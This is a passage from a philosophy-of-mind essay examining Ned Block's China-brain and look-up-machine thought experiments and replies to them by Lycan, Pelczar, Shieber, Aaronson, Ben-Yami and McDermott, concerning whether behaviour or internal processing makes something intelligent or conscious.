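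Block argues that the nation could have your organisation for an hour, or even an instant, whatever happens to it afterwards, because the table describes what a system would do in each state given each input. This is his answer to the objection that an hour is too short, since your organisation includes how you would react to a week of reading the *Reader's Digest*. A flood could ruin the nation's performance, just as a bomb could ruin a computer's. The system would also be extremely slow, but Block replies that there could be intelligent creatures whom we could understand only by time-lapse photography, and who needed slowed-down films to understand us.

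Functionalists can deny that the look-up machine has a mind because it lacks the right internal organisation, but they cannot say this of the nation, which shares your internal organisation as well as your behaviour. If each of your mental states is a state in your table, then the nation has that mental state whenever it is in the corresponding state, so it should be able to feel your headache. Block thinks we have good reason to doubt this, especially for "qualia", the felt qualities of states such as pain or seeing red. If the nation can be in the state that functionalists identify with your headache without feeling any pain, then your headache is not that state.

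### How far to trust the intuition

Strong intuitions can be wrong, including the common one that the nation would feel nothing. Block notes that people before Copernicus found it obvious that the earth stood still. He also admits that a lump of quivering grey matter seems no more likely to have experiences than a crowd of little men does. But he says we know that brains can go together with experience, because we have both, and we have no such knowledge about crowds.

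This is a fair reason for treating the two cases differently, but it only shows that we lack evidence of experience in the nation. Block also wants to show something about functionalism, so he adds a principle about the burden of proof. If a theory has an absurd consequence that we have no independent reason to believe, we cannot explain away the absurdity, and we have no good reason to believe the theory, then we should not accept it. A functionalist can respond by explaining away the absurdity, changing the theory to avoid this consequence, or giving reasons to accept the theory.

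### Putnam's ban on minded parts

Putnam had already restricted the theory in *The Nature of Mental States*, his 1967 paper proposing that pain is a functional state. He stipulated that nothing capable of feeling pain can be divided into parts that each have the kind of organisation that goes with feeling pain. He wanted to exclude swarms of bees, but the stipulation would seem to exclude the nation too, since its parts include a billion people.

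Block asks what this condition forbids. If it excludes only systems whose parts all have minds, it does not exclude the nation, because the artificial body is one of the parts and has no mind. If it excludes any system with even one part that has a mind, it implies that a pregnant woman cannot feel pain. A better version would exclude a system only if parts with minds play a crucial role in giving it its organisation. This version would still exclude the nation but not a pregnant woman.

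To refute the better version, Block imagines a distant region where matter is infinitely divisible and people can be smaller than our elementary particles. These people build spaceships the size of electrons and protons and fly them so as to imitate our particles exactly, producing large quantities of what seem to be oxygen and carbon. You settle there without knowing this. You breathe the air and eat the plants, and after a few years your body consists mostly of these spaceships and their crews. Everything about you now depends on parts that have minds, but your nerve cells work as they always did. Block thinks it would be wrong to conclude that you had lost the ability to think or feel pain.

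Someone could reword the ban to exclude the little men but not the tiny pilots. Block considers this ad hoc, and he thinks the ban might exclude real people anyway. Surgeons have treated some epilepsy patients by cutting the nerves that connect the two halves of the brain, and observations of these patients suggest that each half has the organisation of a being that can feel. If so, each of us is made of parts with minds, and the ban implies that most of us feel no pain.

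The tiny pilots are a good counterexample to the ban, but they also show that we can't call the nation mindless just because the people inside it have thoughts of their own. Block suggests that we react differently to the two cases because the pilots leave your psychology and neurology unchanged, while the little men replace both. He adds in a footnote that our intuitions are less clear in an intermediate case, where each of a billion little men imitates one of your neurons. A functionalist could reply that if we become less sure the system is mindless as its organisation gets closer to ours, perhaps our original reaction was partly to a lack of detail rather than to the little men.

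### The whole and its parts

William Lycan, another functionalist, tried to explain away the absurdity. He thought that we miss the whole because we focus on the parts. If you were small enough to stand among the neurons in a living brain, you would see cells passing chemicals to one another and nothing that looked like a thought. The little men distract us even more because they are much more interesting than neurons. When we picture them reading cards and pressing buttons, we look for a headache among them and do not find one, but functionalists attribute the headache to the whole system that the men make up.

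One reply uses a version of Block's example with a single homunculus, who reads the card, watches all the lights, finds the right entry in the table and presses the button. There is no longer a crowd to distract us from the whole, but most people still doubt that the head contains any mind besides the homunculus's. Lycan's explanation therefore cannot depend on our seeing too many parts. He can still say that we are looking at the wrong thing, since the homunculus is only one part of a system that also includes the card, the table and the body. This gives us a reason to distrust the intuition, but not a reason to think that the nation has a mind.

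Lycan also proposed two changes to the theory. According to Block, one was to include much of human physiology in it, so that the nation would no longer satisfy the definition. This would also exclude intelligent Martians with different bodies. The other was to require that a system's states have the right purposes. The states of an army or an economy are not *for* seeing or remembering in the way that the states of a brain are. This requires an account of purposes, and the usual one appeals to evolution. Block asks you to suppose that your grandparents formed by chance from particles in a swamp. You would then have almost no evolutionary history, so on this account your thoughts would not be about anything, a conclusion few people would accept about themselves.

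### Accepting that the nation thinks

Some functionalists simply accept that the nation has a mind. Whether this is reasonable depends on why they accept it.

Suppose you learned that your oldest friend has always had little men in her head instead of a brain. You might say that this should not change your mind about her intelligence, because she behaves, and would behave, exactly as she would if she had a brain. Block designed his 1981 argument to defeat this reply. If the look-up machine in that argument is mindless, an internal difference can matter even when it never shows in behaviour.

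The argument removes one reason for thinking that your friend has a mind, but it does not show that she lacks one. A functionalist can still appeal to the way her inner states cause one another. But her case is supposed to test whether that is enough for having a mind, so it would be circular to rely on functionalism in judging it. We need some other reason to believe the theory.

Common-sense functionalists usually argued that their definitions follow from platitudes, or from the meanings of mental words. Block found a gap in this argument. Even if we could define every mental term using inputs, outputs and other mental terms, it would not follow that we could define them all without mental terms. Someone who defines pain as the cause of worry, and worry as the effect of pain, need not agree that pain is just the cause of something or that worry is just the effect of something. Ramsey's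 method removes the mental terms from the definitions, and the platitudes do not justify that step.

Psychofunctionalists could argue that it is up to scientists to say what the things they study are, and that psychologists describe mental states by their causal relations. Block replied that the same reasoning fails in physics. A proton and an antiproton have matching places in the laws of physics, so if we defined each by its place, replacing the names of particles and their properties with variables, the definitions would be the same. But they are different particles, and they destroy each other when they meet. A psychofunctionalist can reply that minds are a special case, since mental states might consist in their causal relations even if protons do not. This position is coherent, but it gives up the general argument from how science works.

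### What the case shows about belief

Block's objection is much stronger for pain than for belief. He distinguishes a copy of you that satisfies only the common-sense theory from one that satisfies every true theory in scientific psychology. Suppose little men each carry out a basic operation of your psychology, such as producing items from a list or checking whether two items match. Psychologists might discover that to remember something is to have stored a sentence-like representation of it. If one of the little men has stored such a representation, we have good reason to say that the whole system remembers. Block asks what better reason there could be to attribute a mental state to something than that our best theory of that state is true of it.

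He does not think that this reason extends to experience, because he doubts that psychologists' theories of information processing explain experience at all. Suppose one of two identical twins has lenses fitted at birth that swap red and green. Both grow up calling grass "green" and fire engines "red". At twenty-one they may be functionally alike, although grass looks to one as fire engines look to the other. Beliefs seem to depend on functional organisation in a way that colour experiences may not. If one person believes that the bridge is safe and the road is flooded, and another believes the reverse, they would surely act differently in some situation.

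One objection concerns the copy's beliefs about its own feelings. If the copy has all your beliefs, and you believe that you have a headache, then it believes that it has one too. If it feels nothing, this belief is false, but some philosophers think that nobody can be wrong about being in pain. Block thinks that people can be wrong about this. He adds that if they could not be wrong, the objection would also count against functionalism about belief, because a copy without pain could not believe that it was in pain, whatever its organisation.

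The remaining case is a nation that copies only your common-sense organisation. Here Block does doubt that there is any mind at all. His principle is that if our sole reason for crediting something with a mind is that someone built it to match us in this way, then differences in its processing or physiology are reasons for doubt. The Martians also process information differently from us, but the principle does not apply to them because nobody built them to imitate us. The principle is a sensible guide to evidence, but it does not explain what makes it true that the Martians have beliefs and the nation does not, if that is so. The two could have the same common-sense organisation and differ only in their origin, which does not seem to settle whether something thinks now.

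Readers of Block describe his position differently. Pautz and Stoljar say he credits some artificial systems, including the robot controlled by the people of China, with beliefs but not with experiences. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, calls him an "organicist", someone who thinks that only a biological organism can have a mind comparable to ours. Pelczar cites a comment Block made in 2022, after a Google engineer said that one of the company's language models was sentient. Block wrote that the only systems we are sure are sentient process information using electrical and chemical signals, and that it would be foolish to assume this is unimportant. That comment is about sentience, so it does not conflict with what Block said about belief in 1978, and Pautz and Stoljar's description fits both.

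### Does the internal wiring matter?

Some philosophers, including Pelczar, think functionalists have been too strict. Most functionalists, he says, require a thinker to have the right organisation throughout. He defends the view that the brain's "internal wiring", meaning everything between the nerve cells that receive signals from the body and those that send signals back to it, is irrelevant as long as it connects the brain's inputs with its outputs in the right way. On this view, your beliefs consist in the activity of the brain's input and output cells and in how the output cells would respond to each input.

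The view is close to behaviourism, but it concerns signals at the edges of the brain rather than the movements of the body. A paralysed woman keeps her beliefs because her brain would still send the same signals, even if they no longer reach her muscles. If surgeons reconnected a sane man's brain to his body in a way that made him act madly, Pelczar would say the man was still sane.

Pelczar attributes an earlier version of this view to Armstrong and Lewis. The attribution fits Armstrong, who described a mental state as one "apt for the bringing about of behaviour of a certain sort". It fits Lewis less well, at least on the Ramsey definition. In Block's example, a state counts as pain partly because it causes the state that plays the role of worry, and a system could have the right inputs and outputs without two states related in this way.

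Pelczar's causal argument begins with the ordinary idea that beliefs and desires are directly responsible for the behaviour by which we recognise them. He then argues that the way the brain's outputs depend on its inputs is directly responsible for this behaviour, so this dependence must be what beliefs and desires are. A functionalist can question whether beliefs cause behaviour directly. A woman's belief that it will rain may lead her to worry about her shoes, then to remember where her umbrella is, and only then to reach for it. If beliefs often affect behaviour through other mental states, we should not expect to find them by looking for the last cause before the movement.

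Pelczar's other main argument is evolutionary. Brains evolved to think, and natural selection could affect their wiring mainly through what the wiring made bodies do. He concludes that thinking consists in the useful connections between input and output. But selection could favour a process for its results even if the process and its results are different things. Pelczar accepts that there is room for disagreement, but says his opponents must give a good reason why the wiring should matter in itself.

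Pelczar also considers an operation on one small part of your brain. Suppose this part is in one state whenever you believe a certain claim is true and in another whenever you believe it is false. Surgeons switch its state and at the same time alter its connections so that the switch has no effect on the rest of your brain. Pelczar says they have not changed your belief. He compares the part to a rod that normally turns a magnet and so produces an electrical field. If someone loosens the rod, turning it no longer has this effect. He seems right about the belief, but a functionalist who cares about wiring can agree with him. The part's new state either does what the old state did or no longer does anything, so its role does not support the claim that you have changed your mind. The example counts against identifying a belief with a piece of brain regardless of its connections, but functionalists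 have never made that identification.

Pelczar's view is more liberal than the one Block attacked. It implies that the nation of China has your beliefs, and that the look-up machine would have them too if it matched your brain's inputs and outputs. Pelczar also adapts an argument from David Chalmers to argue that such systems would have your experiences. Suppose that a device with the same inputs and outputs as your visual cortex can take over its work at the flip of a switch. If the device produced no experience, flipping the switch back and forth would make your visual experience vanish and return. If it swapped the colours, the colours you see would change with each flip. But the rest of your brain would receive the same signals either way, so you would go on believing that nothing had changed. Pelczar thinks that a sane and sober person could not be so badly wrong about their own experience.

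Chalmers used a silicon device that copied the internal organisation of the cortex as well as its inputs and outputs. Pelczar replaces it with a computer that looks up its responses in spreadsheets. He can do this only if the person's beliefs stay the same whatever happens inside the device, which his earlier arguments were meant to establish. Chalmers's version assumes less, and a team of people with radios could in principle replace the silicon. Functionalists need a reason, independent of the nation's behaviour, to think that it would have experiences, and Chalmers's version provides one. Block could resist even this version, because he already denies that people are always right about their own pain. But he would have to accept that someone's whole field of vision could go blank and come back without her noticing.

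## Whether a machine too large to build can refute a theory

Block's look-up machine must store a reply for every turn a conversation might take, so it would be too large for anyone to build. Some critics conclude that we can learn nothing about intelligence from it. Whether they are right depends on whether the behavioural criterion is meant as a definition, which has to fit every possible case, or as a rule of evidence, which only has to work for things we might meet.

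### How large the store would be

Block himself estimates the machine's size, starting from the psychologist George Miller's figure of 10³⁰ grammatical twenty-word English sentences. He supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains a hundred such sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible strings. The tree version of the machine needs far fewer because it stores only one reply to each remark. The interrogator makes fifty of the hundred remarks, so the tree ends in (10¹⁵)⁵⁰, or 10⁷⁵⁰, branches. The replies at earlier turns add almost nothing to this total.

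The universe could not store a tree this large. As *Hempel's dilemma and the physics of computation* explains, the number of bits in a system is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct states available to it, so a system with 1,024 possible states holds ten bits. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, the physicist Seth Lloyd calculates that the universe has about 10⁹⁰ bits available in matter, or about 10¹²⁰ if we include gravitation. Even at one bit per reply, the tree would fill 10⁶³⁰ universes. Lloyd also calculates that the universe can have performed no more than 10¹²⁰ elementary operations since it began, so there has not been time to write the replies either. At one bit per reply, the universe could store a tree for eight remarks, less than ten minutes of conversation at Block's pace.

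Block suggests some ways to shrink the machine, such as limiting the test to Basic English, which has only 850 words. But the number of turns matters more than the vocabulary. Even if the interrogator had only a thousand remarks to choose from at each turn, fifty turns would require 10¹⁵⁰ branches. The tree would fit only if the choice fell to about 250 remarks.

Block also points out that the machine performs much better than it needs to. People misread sentences, get bored, talk without listening and would probably complain about the length of the test. A machine that did only as well as most people might combine a few trees with tricks like ELIZA's. He admits that such tricks only postpone the combinatorial explosion, since "the whole point of the machine is to substitute memory for intelligence". Relying on them would also make the machine a less convincing counterexample, because a behaviourist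 could deny that its evasions were sensible replies.

### What a merely possible machine can refute

Block's main answer is that the machine only has to be logically possible. Its description must not contain a contradiction, but the machine could violate the laws of nature. If someone defined a bachelor as an unmarried man less than ten feet tall, we could reject the definition without finding a taller unmarried man, because we know we would call him a bachelor. Behaviourists generally offered their accounts as analyses of concepts, and Block finds it hard to see how else to take the claim that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly. He asks what evidence, apart from evidence about language, could support the claim as a scientific hypothesis.

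A behaviourist might instead offer the claim as a background law of psychology, which we should accept because it belongs to a successful theory. Block answers that nobody has given any reason to expect a successful theory to contain it. He adds that the machine might be compatible with the laws of nature. If matter in some region were infinitely divisible, the whole store could fit into a space the size of a human head. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007) replies in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* that current physics rules this out. According to the holographic principle, a region's surface area limits the information it can hold, however finely its matter divides.

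Block next argues that any laws of nature the machine breaks are presumably laws of physics, not of psychology. People might think just as they do now even if gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square. Similarly, people with our psychology could live in a world that had room for the machine. The proposed law would be false in that world, so Block concludes that it is not a law of human psychology.

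This overlooks the fact that generalisations about living things often depend on physics. Every animal the size of a horse has a heart, since oxygen spreads through tissue too slowly to reach its organs unaided. Horses without hearts might exist in a world where oxygen spread instantly, but that wouldn't make the generalisation false in ours. Similarly, it might be true in our world that anything able to reply sensibly to every remark is intelligent, and true partly because memory takes up space.

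Block has a better reply in a footnote. Suppose that in our world intelligence and the capacity to reply sensibly always go together. A merely possible exception is enough to refute the claim that they are the same thing. If they are different things, either their connection is an ultimate law of nature, which he thinks is obviously wrong, or some mechanism explains it. Perhaps intelligence requires a certain cognitive structure, and anything with that structure can converse. In that case the law would hold, but we should identify intelligence with the structure rather than the capacity, just as we do not identify having a heart with being large.

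The criterion is easier to defend as a rule of evidence. Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, whom McDermott quotes, argue that Turing needed his claim about the imitation game to be true only in the actual world. This restriction affects what counts as a counterexample, although McDermott does not see what difference possible worlds make. A doctor can rely on a blood test even if some imaginary substance would also turn it positive. Similarly, if nothing in our universe could pass the Turing test by looking up whole conversations, the logical possibility of such a machine is no reason to distrust a pass. A defender of psychologism can accept this, because it concerns how we recognise intelligence, not what intelligence is.

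### Tests without a time limit

The programmers have to know how long the test will last to know when to stop writing. An objector might therefore propose ending the test at a random time, so that no finite store is sure to be large enough. Block replies that people have limits too. Few people could pass a test that lasted ninety years and nobody could pass one that lasted five hundred, so if intelligence required the capacity to pass a test of any length, no human being would be intelligent. Even if every disease were cured, everyone would eventually die in an accident. Programmers could then make machines that lasted as long as the median human life, and the typical machine would do as well as the typical person.

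However, linguists often credit people with unlimited capacities. Noam Chomsky says that we can understand sentences of any length, and that only obstacles such as boredom, distraction, limited memory and death stop us. If we ignore these obstacles, people can presumably pass a test of any length, and the look-up machine still cannot. Block agrees, but says that a behaviourist cannot ignore them, because that means separating the mechanisms of language from those of memory and motivation. It may not even make sense to give the language mechanisms more memory and leave them otherwise unchanged, since language and memory might be inseparable.

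The objector is right that people differ from the machine. A person with more memory might be able to keep up a longer conversation, while extra blank tape would be useless to the machine until somebody wrote more replies on it. But this is a difference in how they produce their replies, so it supports psychologism.

A behaviourist could try to avoid mental terms by ignoring only death from natural causes. Each machine would then have a fixed limit on how long it could converse, but no individual person would. Block answers that we do not know whether people can erase long-term memories. If they cannot, their memories will eventually fill up and they will no longer be able to converse. Beings who went senile this way after two hundred years could still have been intelligent until then. And if human memory can hold only two hundred years of conversation, programmers might match it with conversations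 that loop back to the beginning after a thousand years.

Finally, Block imagines programmers who keep adding replies while the test goes on, reusing tape that the machine has already passed. They never see the interrogator's remarks, so the machine still does the responding. Block notes that the additions could logically come about by chance, so the machine need not rely on the programmers' continuing intelligence. Such a machine could pass a test of any length, and he concludes that even this capacity is not sufficient for intelligence.

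### Replying without an exponential explosion

Dennett proposed his condition against exponentially growing search in 1978, when he responded to an early version of Block's paper at a conference. He told Block that he accepted the behavioural definition with this condition added. By the figures above, each extra remark from the interrogator multiplies the number of replies the look-up machine needs by 10¹⁵, so the machine does not meet Dennett's condition.

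Block called the condition psychologistic and also posed a dilemma. The condition may allow the look-up machine to count as intelligent if a system need only *postpone* the explosion, but it may exclude people if a system must *avoid* the explosion altogether. A chess player who considers every reply to every move faces many times more positions with each step she looks ahead, so she stops after a few steps. Block thinks our thinking in general may work like this.

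The dilemma is less damaging than he suggests. No pure look-up machine in our universe could postpone the explosion for an hour of unrestricted conversation. One could in a universe with more room for storage, but it would be strange for a definition to make the same machine intelligent or not depending on how much storage was available. A human head is far too small to hold 10⁷⁵⁰ replies, so whatever we do when we play chess, we do not converse by storing every possible conversation. A condition on the storage that conversation requires could therefore exclude the machine without excluding us.

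Shieber proposes a condition of this kind. He points out that the machine's search is simple but its storage grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. On his "compact conception", a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks without such growth. Block had called Dennett's condition ad hoc, partly because devices that calculate what a person would do might meet it. Shieber thinks his version has a clear rationale, since it excludes memorised answers, which are what we object to in the look-up machine. He also reports that Block told him in 2002 that his own earlier claim about a device that simulates your psychology "goes too far". If that device might be intelligent, the fact that it meets the condition is less of an objection.

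### Shieber's proof by questioning

Shieber argues that a conversation can settle, with a tiny chance of error, whether a system meets the compact conception, even though that depends on what goes on inside the system. He takes the idea from interactive proofs in computer science, in which one party convinces another of something by answering random questions.

Suppose Peter tells Victoria that two huge networks of dots and lines are connected in different ways, and she cannot check this herself. She secretly picks one of the networks at random, redraws it with the dots shuffled, and asks him which one it was. If the networks differ and Peter can compare them, he will always know. If they are the same, he can only guess, so his chance of answering k such questions correctly is 1 in 2ᵏ, which is less than one in a million for twenty questions. Victoria can make her remaining doubt as small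 as she likes by asking more questions, although she has not deduced that the networks differ.

Shieber first uses this kind of reasoning to get from a few good conversations to a general capacity. A machine that typed at random might reply sensibly for an hour by luck. He counts a system as having a general capacity if it would reply sensibly to at least half of all possible sequences of remarks, whether or not anyone ever tries them. (He could have chosen a higher figure, but not 100 per cent, because people sometimes fail too.) The judge draws k sequences at random and passes the system if it handles at least three-quarters of them. This is like throwing darts at random to estimate how much of a board is red. If the system can really handle less than half of the sequences, its chance of passing is below e^(−k/16). That is about 1 in 500 for a hundred sequences and about 1 in 140 million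 for three hundred. (Shieber prints a smaller figure for three hundred, which does not fit his formula.)

A machine given the judge's questions in advance could memorise the answers using a modest amount of storage. But she chooses her questions at random, so a machine that relies on memory must store answers to a large share of everything she might have asked. If her remarks carry n bits of information, she has about 2ⁿ possible sequences to choose from. A machine with S bits of storage therefore cannot have memorised its answers if n is much larger than log₂ S.

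Shieber then looks for a value of S that no machine could exceed. He starts with the smallest length at which quantum theory allows information to be stored, about 10⁻³⁵ metres, and assumes one bit for each volume of that width. This gives at most 10¹⁸⁴ bits for the universe, which he raises to 10²⁰⁰ to be safe. The logarithm of this number is about 670 bits. English carries about five bits per word, so the judge needs some 140 words, which take less than a minute to say. If the estimate were too low by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, she would need about 800 words, still under five minutes. Even an error that large adds few words because each extra word multiplies the number of possible conversations by about thirty-two. The limit comes sooner than on Block's figures mainly because five bits per word implies about 10³⁰ possible twenty-word remarks, whereas Block assumes 10¹⁵.

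A system that passes enough one-minute tests, then, almost certainly has a general capacity to reply sensibly and has not memorised its replies. Shieber accepts that Block's machine is conceptually possible and that passing the test does not logically guarantee intelligence. He claims only to have answered Block's argument, and says another argument against the test might succeed.

Shieber's calculation assumes that the judge draws independently and evenly from all possible sequences of remarks, which no human judge does. People tend to ask familiar kinds of questions, and a program could handle these well but fail on most of the rest. Shieber thinks a judge who chooses each question in light of earlier answers can do even better than random sampling. That is plausible for a suspicious judge, but his formula does not cover this case. He also notes that someone who reads the transcript afterwards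 does not get the same proof, because only the judge knows that nobody arranged the questions beforehand. And a six-line program could pass two tests at once by relaying each judge's remarks to the other, as Jones did with his grandmasters.

The argument is also limited because it excludes only the storage of whole conversations. A program that gave the same answer to a thousand wordings of a question would need much less storage. It would have to recognise that the wordings were equivalent, so it would no longer be a pure look-up machine, but it might still fall well short of thinking. We therefore need a separate reason to believe that sensible conversation with limited storage is enough for intelligence.

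### What a compact program would have to contain

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses a possible reason in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). Complexity theorists study how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size n. They usually call a method efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial, such as n², and inefficient if it grows exponentially, like 2ⁿ. When n is 100, n² is ten thousand and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

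Aaronson uses the look-up table mainly to answer people who say that no computer could ever pass the Turing test. He assumes that two people would never need to exchange more than 10²⁰ bits before one concluded that the other was conscious. A table of what a person would do after every possible exchange of that length would be far too large to fit in the universe, but it would be finite, and a computer can in principle work from any finite table. The physicist Roger Penrose's appeal to the limits of computability therefore cannot show that computers must fail. A critic would have to claim that every program that passes needs resources that grow exponentially with the length of the test, so that no program could do much better than the table. Aaronson sees no compelling evidence for this claim and little hope of proving it.

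Aaronson is more cautious about whether efficiency shows that something thinks. John Searle's "Chinese room" thought experiment is meant to show that a program could pass the Turing test and understand nothing. Some critics reply that Searle makes us imagine a program as simple as a giant look-up table, which could not exist. To explain how a compact program could converse, they argue, we would have to suppose that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason. Aaronson finds this reply extremely interesting, but it seems to him to imply that a program could be sentient *because* its computational demands grew only polynomially, and he is reluctant to take a position on that.

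We can accept the critics' explanation without drawing this conclusion. If a compact program could converse only because it had concepts and could reason, its concepts and reasoning would be our grounds for saying that it thinks, and its compactness would be a clue that it had them. For some tasks, compactness is not even a clue. In *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?*, Šekrst and Skansi (2021) think that efficiency is necessary for consciousness, at least for certain problems, but deny that it is sufficient, since an ordinary computer easily multiplies ten-digit numbers.

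They also endorse Ian Parberry's objection to Searle that computation requires resources in every possible world. Even if Parberry is right, this does not rule out Block's machine. Block needs only a possible world with enough memory for an hour's conversation, even if that memory requires resources.

### Whether a limit on size is a limit on processing

A sensible limit on a machine's size has to concern how much storage its way of finding replies *requires*, rather than how much storage it *has*. Suppose we attached enough blank tape to Aunt Bertha to hold 10⁷⁵⁰ replies and left her brain as it was. She would then have as much storage as the look-up machine, but she would not stop thinking, so a limit on the storage a system has would wrongly exclude her. A behaviourist could limit an external feature of a machine, such as its weight, without saying anything about how the machine works.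 But the storage that its way of finding replies requires is a fact about its information processing, so a behaviourist cannot limit it in the same way.

The condition restricts almost nothing else about the processing, which need not resemble ours, so it does not exclude the Martians. But two systems could behave alike in every situation and differ in whether they meet it, so, as Block said, anyone who makes it part of the definition of intelligence has accepted psychologism. Shieber's argument does not change this. He shows how a judge who knows some physics could learn from a conversation that a system meets the condition, but in a universe with unlimited storage, she could not learn this from the same conversation.

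## Whether the look-up machine lacks a mind

Even if some universe had room for Block's machine and somebody built it there, Block's argument would depend on the premise that the machine has no thoughts. His case for psychologism also requires that it lacks thoughts because of its internal processing. The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees that the machine has no thoughts but gives a different explanation, while McDermott thinks we have no right to assume that it has none.

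### Where the intuition comes from

David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson, in *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, imagine that each of us has a "Blockhead twin", a version of Block's look-up robot built to match one person for up to 150 years. They say the "clearest intuition" about the twin is that it has no intelligence or understanding at all. They admit that this is only an intuition and that they have not described an experiment that shows it.

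One might distrust an intuition about something so unlike anything that could exist. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson reply that the twin closely resembles some familiar cases. Someone who can play chess only by asking an expert about every move does not understand chess, and someone who can give square roots only by looking them up in a table does not fully understand what a square root is.

But we can expose these people by asking the second one for a root that is not in the table, or by changing a rule of chess when no expert is around. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson point out that one new rule could make a chess player's chart of moves useless, so they imagine a chart with extra branches for every possible change. The twin's store is complete in the same way, so such tests would not expose the twin. A behaviourist can therefore agree with Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson about all the familiar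 cases and still say that the twin understands.

McDermott suspects that the intuition that the machine has no mind comes from picturing a clerk who looks things up. We notice that the clerk needs no understanding of the conversation and conclude that the machine has none, but no part of the machine is a clerk. If the machine remembers anything, he says, it remembers being asked three arithmetic problems, as Aunt Bertha would, and not looking up its answers, just as you do not remember sending signals between parts of your brain. This is a good reason not to infer that the machine understands nothing from the fact that the clerk needn't, but it does not show that the machine remembers anything.

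Nobody appears to have asked ordinary people about the look-up machine. The nearest experiments are about robots. Sytsma's *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind* discusses several in which people made judgements about Jimmy, a simple robot that does not look human. Scientific American describes research in which people willingly ascribed some mental states to a robot, but not conscious feelings. They were more willing to ascribe feelings to a creature with a human-looking body, even when the researchers controlled for whether it had a processor or a brain. So appearance can affect judgements, at least those about consciousness, independently of what is inside. To test Block's premise, a survey would have to compare a robot that looks up its responses with one that works them out.

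Even that survey would not settle whose judgement counts. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, some researchers claim that judgements about imaginary cases vary between demographic groups and depend on the order in which people consider the cases. It is still unclear whether philosophers are immune to these influences.

How much this matters depends on what the intuition is used to prove. If a behaviourist says that "intelligent" means "able to reply sensibly", competent speakers' reluctance to call the machine intelligent is good evidence against that claim. It is much weaker evidence against someone who offers a theory of what thinking is and is prepared to correct common opinion. To answer that theorist, Block must also explain why the machine is not intelligent.

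### Ben-Yami's explanation

In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), Ben-Yami argues that Block's machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. He concludes that the example supports a version of behaviourism. He also endorses Wittgenstein's view that, as far as psychology is concerned, there may be chaos inside.

Ben-Yami compares the machine's answers to a poetic dialogue in which one man whispers the lines to another. On one way of developing the comparison, the man who speaks the lines produces the right words at the right moments, but he is repeating poetry rather than composing it. We can know this without knowing anything about his brain. The machine likewise repeats what its programmers wrote. If we describe its behaviour only by listing which sentences follow which, we leave out that it is reciting.

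An earlier argument of Ben-Yami's suggests another defect in the machine's use of language. In Searle's Chinese room, a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following instructions in English. Ben-Yami's *A note on the chinese room* (1993) points out that the man could not correctly answer "What is the time?", although any real speaker of Chinese can. The typing machine has the same problem because it receives only typed remarks. At a given point in a conversation, it would give the same answer at noon and at midnight. The programmers could have Aunt Bertha say that she has left her watch at home, but they could likewise only supply excuses for when she is asked to describe the room or report what she has just heard outside, which a real speaker can do.

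This is a serious objection to the claim that the typing machine behaves just as a speaker would. It does not work against Block's robot, whose store has entries for what the robot sees as well as for what people tell it. If someone asks the time when the wall clock shows ten past four, the robot says it is ten past four. It fetches a book when someone asks for one, and complains if the book is missing. So if the robot has no mind, the reason cannot be that it is unable to connect words with things.

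Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson agree that Searle's room does not understand the Chinese word for "book", because it responds only to words and never to books. They then suppose that the man in the room, whom they call Tex, receives signals from a robot's eyes and ears and controls its movements by following instructions that contain a program for the mind of a Cantonese-speaking woman. They think that someone then understands Chinese. They call her Lin, and say that she might believe she is entering Kowloon while Tex, in Dallas, has never heard of the place. Yet they deny that a look-up robot understands anything, even if it behaves exactly as a person would. Both robots respond properly to the world, so the reason for treating them differently must lie in how they produce their responses.

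The comparison with whispered lines applies to the look-up robot, whose programmers wrote all its responses, but not to the copy that Block imagined arising by accident, whose responses nobody wrote. Ben-Yami could say that the copy's sounds are not language, because nobody ever meant anything by them. What counts as linguistic behaviour would then depend on where the words came from, and two systems could do the same things in every situation without behaving alike. That view would be very different from the behaviourism that Block attacked. A stricter behaviourist could say instead that the robot and its accidental copy both think, but would then have to reject the premise that Ben-Yami and Block share.

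### McDermott's table made from a mind

The first of McDermott's three ground rules for discussing the machine is that its table must cover every possible conversation, with no tricks to save space. If someone relies on tricks, we need to know what they are before we can call the result trivial.

The second rule is that nobody may build the table by having people act out all the conversations. McDermott supports this with a series of cases. First, an actor pretends to be Aunt Bertha and types her replies to the judge, which is plainly cheating. Next, an enormous crowd of actors prepares for the judge's next remark, each recording a reply to one thing the judge might say. The machine plays the recording that fits, and the actors prepare for the remark after that. McDermott says the judge is still communicating with the actors, only with a delay. The actors could work two remarks ahead, then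 three, until they had recorded the whole table before the conversation began. He finds no point in the series at which the machine stops being a mere channel for the actors' thoughts.

Block distinguished the cases by saying that nothing the interrogator types reaches the people who write the replies. This is true only of the last case in McDermott's series. In all the earlier ones, the interrogator's remarks affect what the actors do next. So the distinction is real, but it may not affect whose intelligence the replies display.

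McDermott's third rule is to leave open the possibility that a computer program could model everything about a human mind except conscious experience. If this is impossible, he is willing to grant that any program that passed the Turing test would be unintelligent, for roughly the reason that a perpetual-motion machine would get poor mileage. If it is possible, some program could converse as Aunt Bertha would because it had her beliefs and desires. McDermott then shows how to turn that program into a look-up table:

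1. The original program reads a remark, works out a reply from a store of what Aunt Bertha believes, updates the store, and goes back to read the next remark.
2. We add a timer that stops the program after an hour, which limits how often it can repeat this cycle.
3. Directly after the instruction to read a remark, we insert a separate branch for every remark the judge could make. McDermott estimates that there are about 10³⁶⁷.
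4. Each branch now deals with a single known remark, so we can do all its calculations in advance. Where the program would have used a random number, we choose one now. Only an instruction to print a certain reply remains, together with an updated store of beliefs.
5. We do the same for the second remark within each branch, then for the third, until every branch has used up the hour.
6. We discard the stores of beliefs, which the program no longer needs, and rearrange the branches as one long list. Each item on the list checks the conversation so far and prints a reply.

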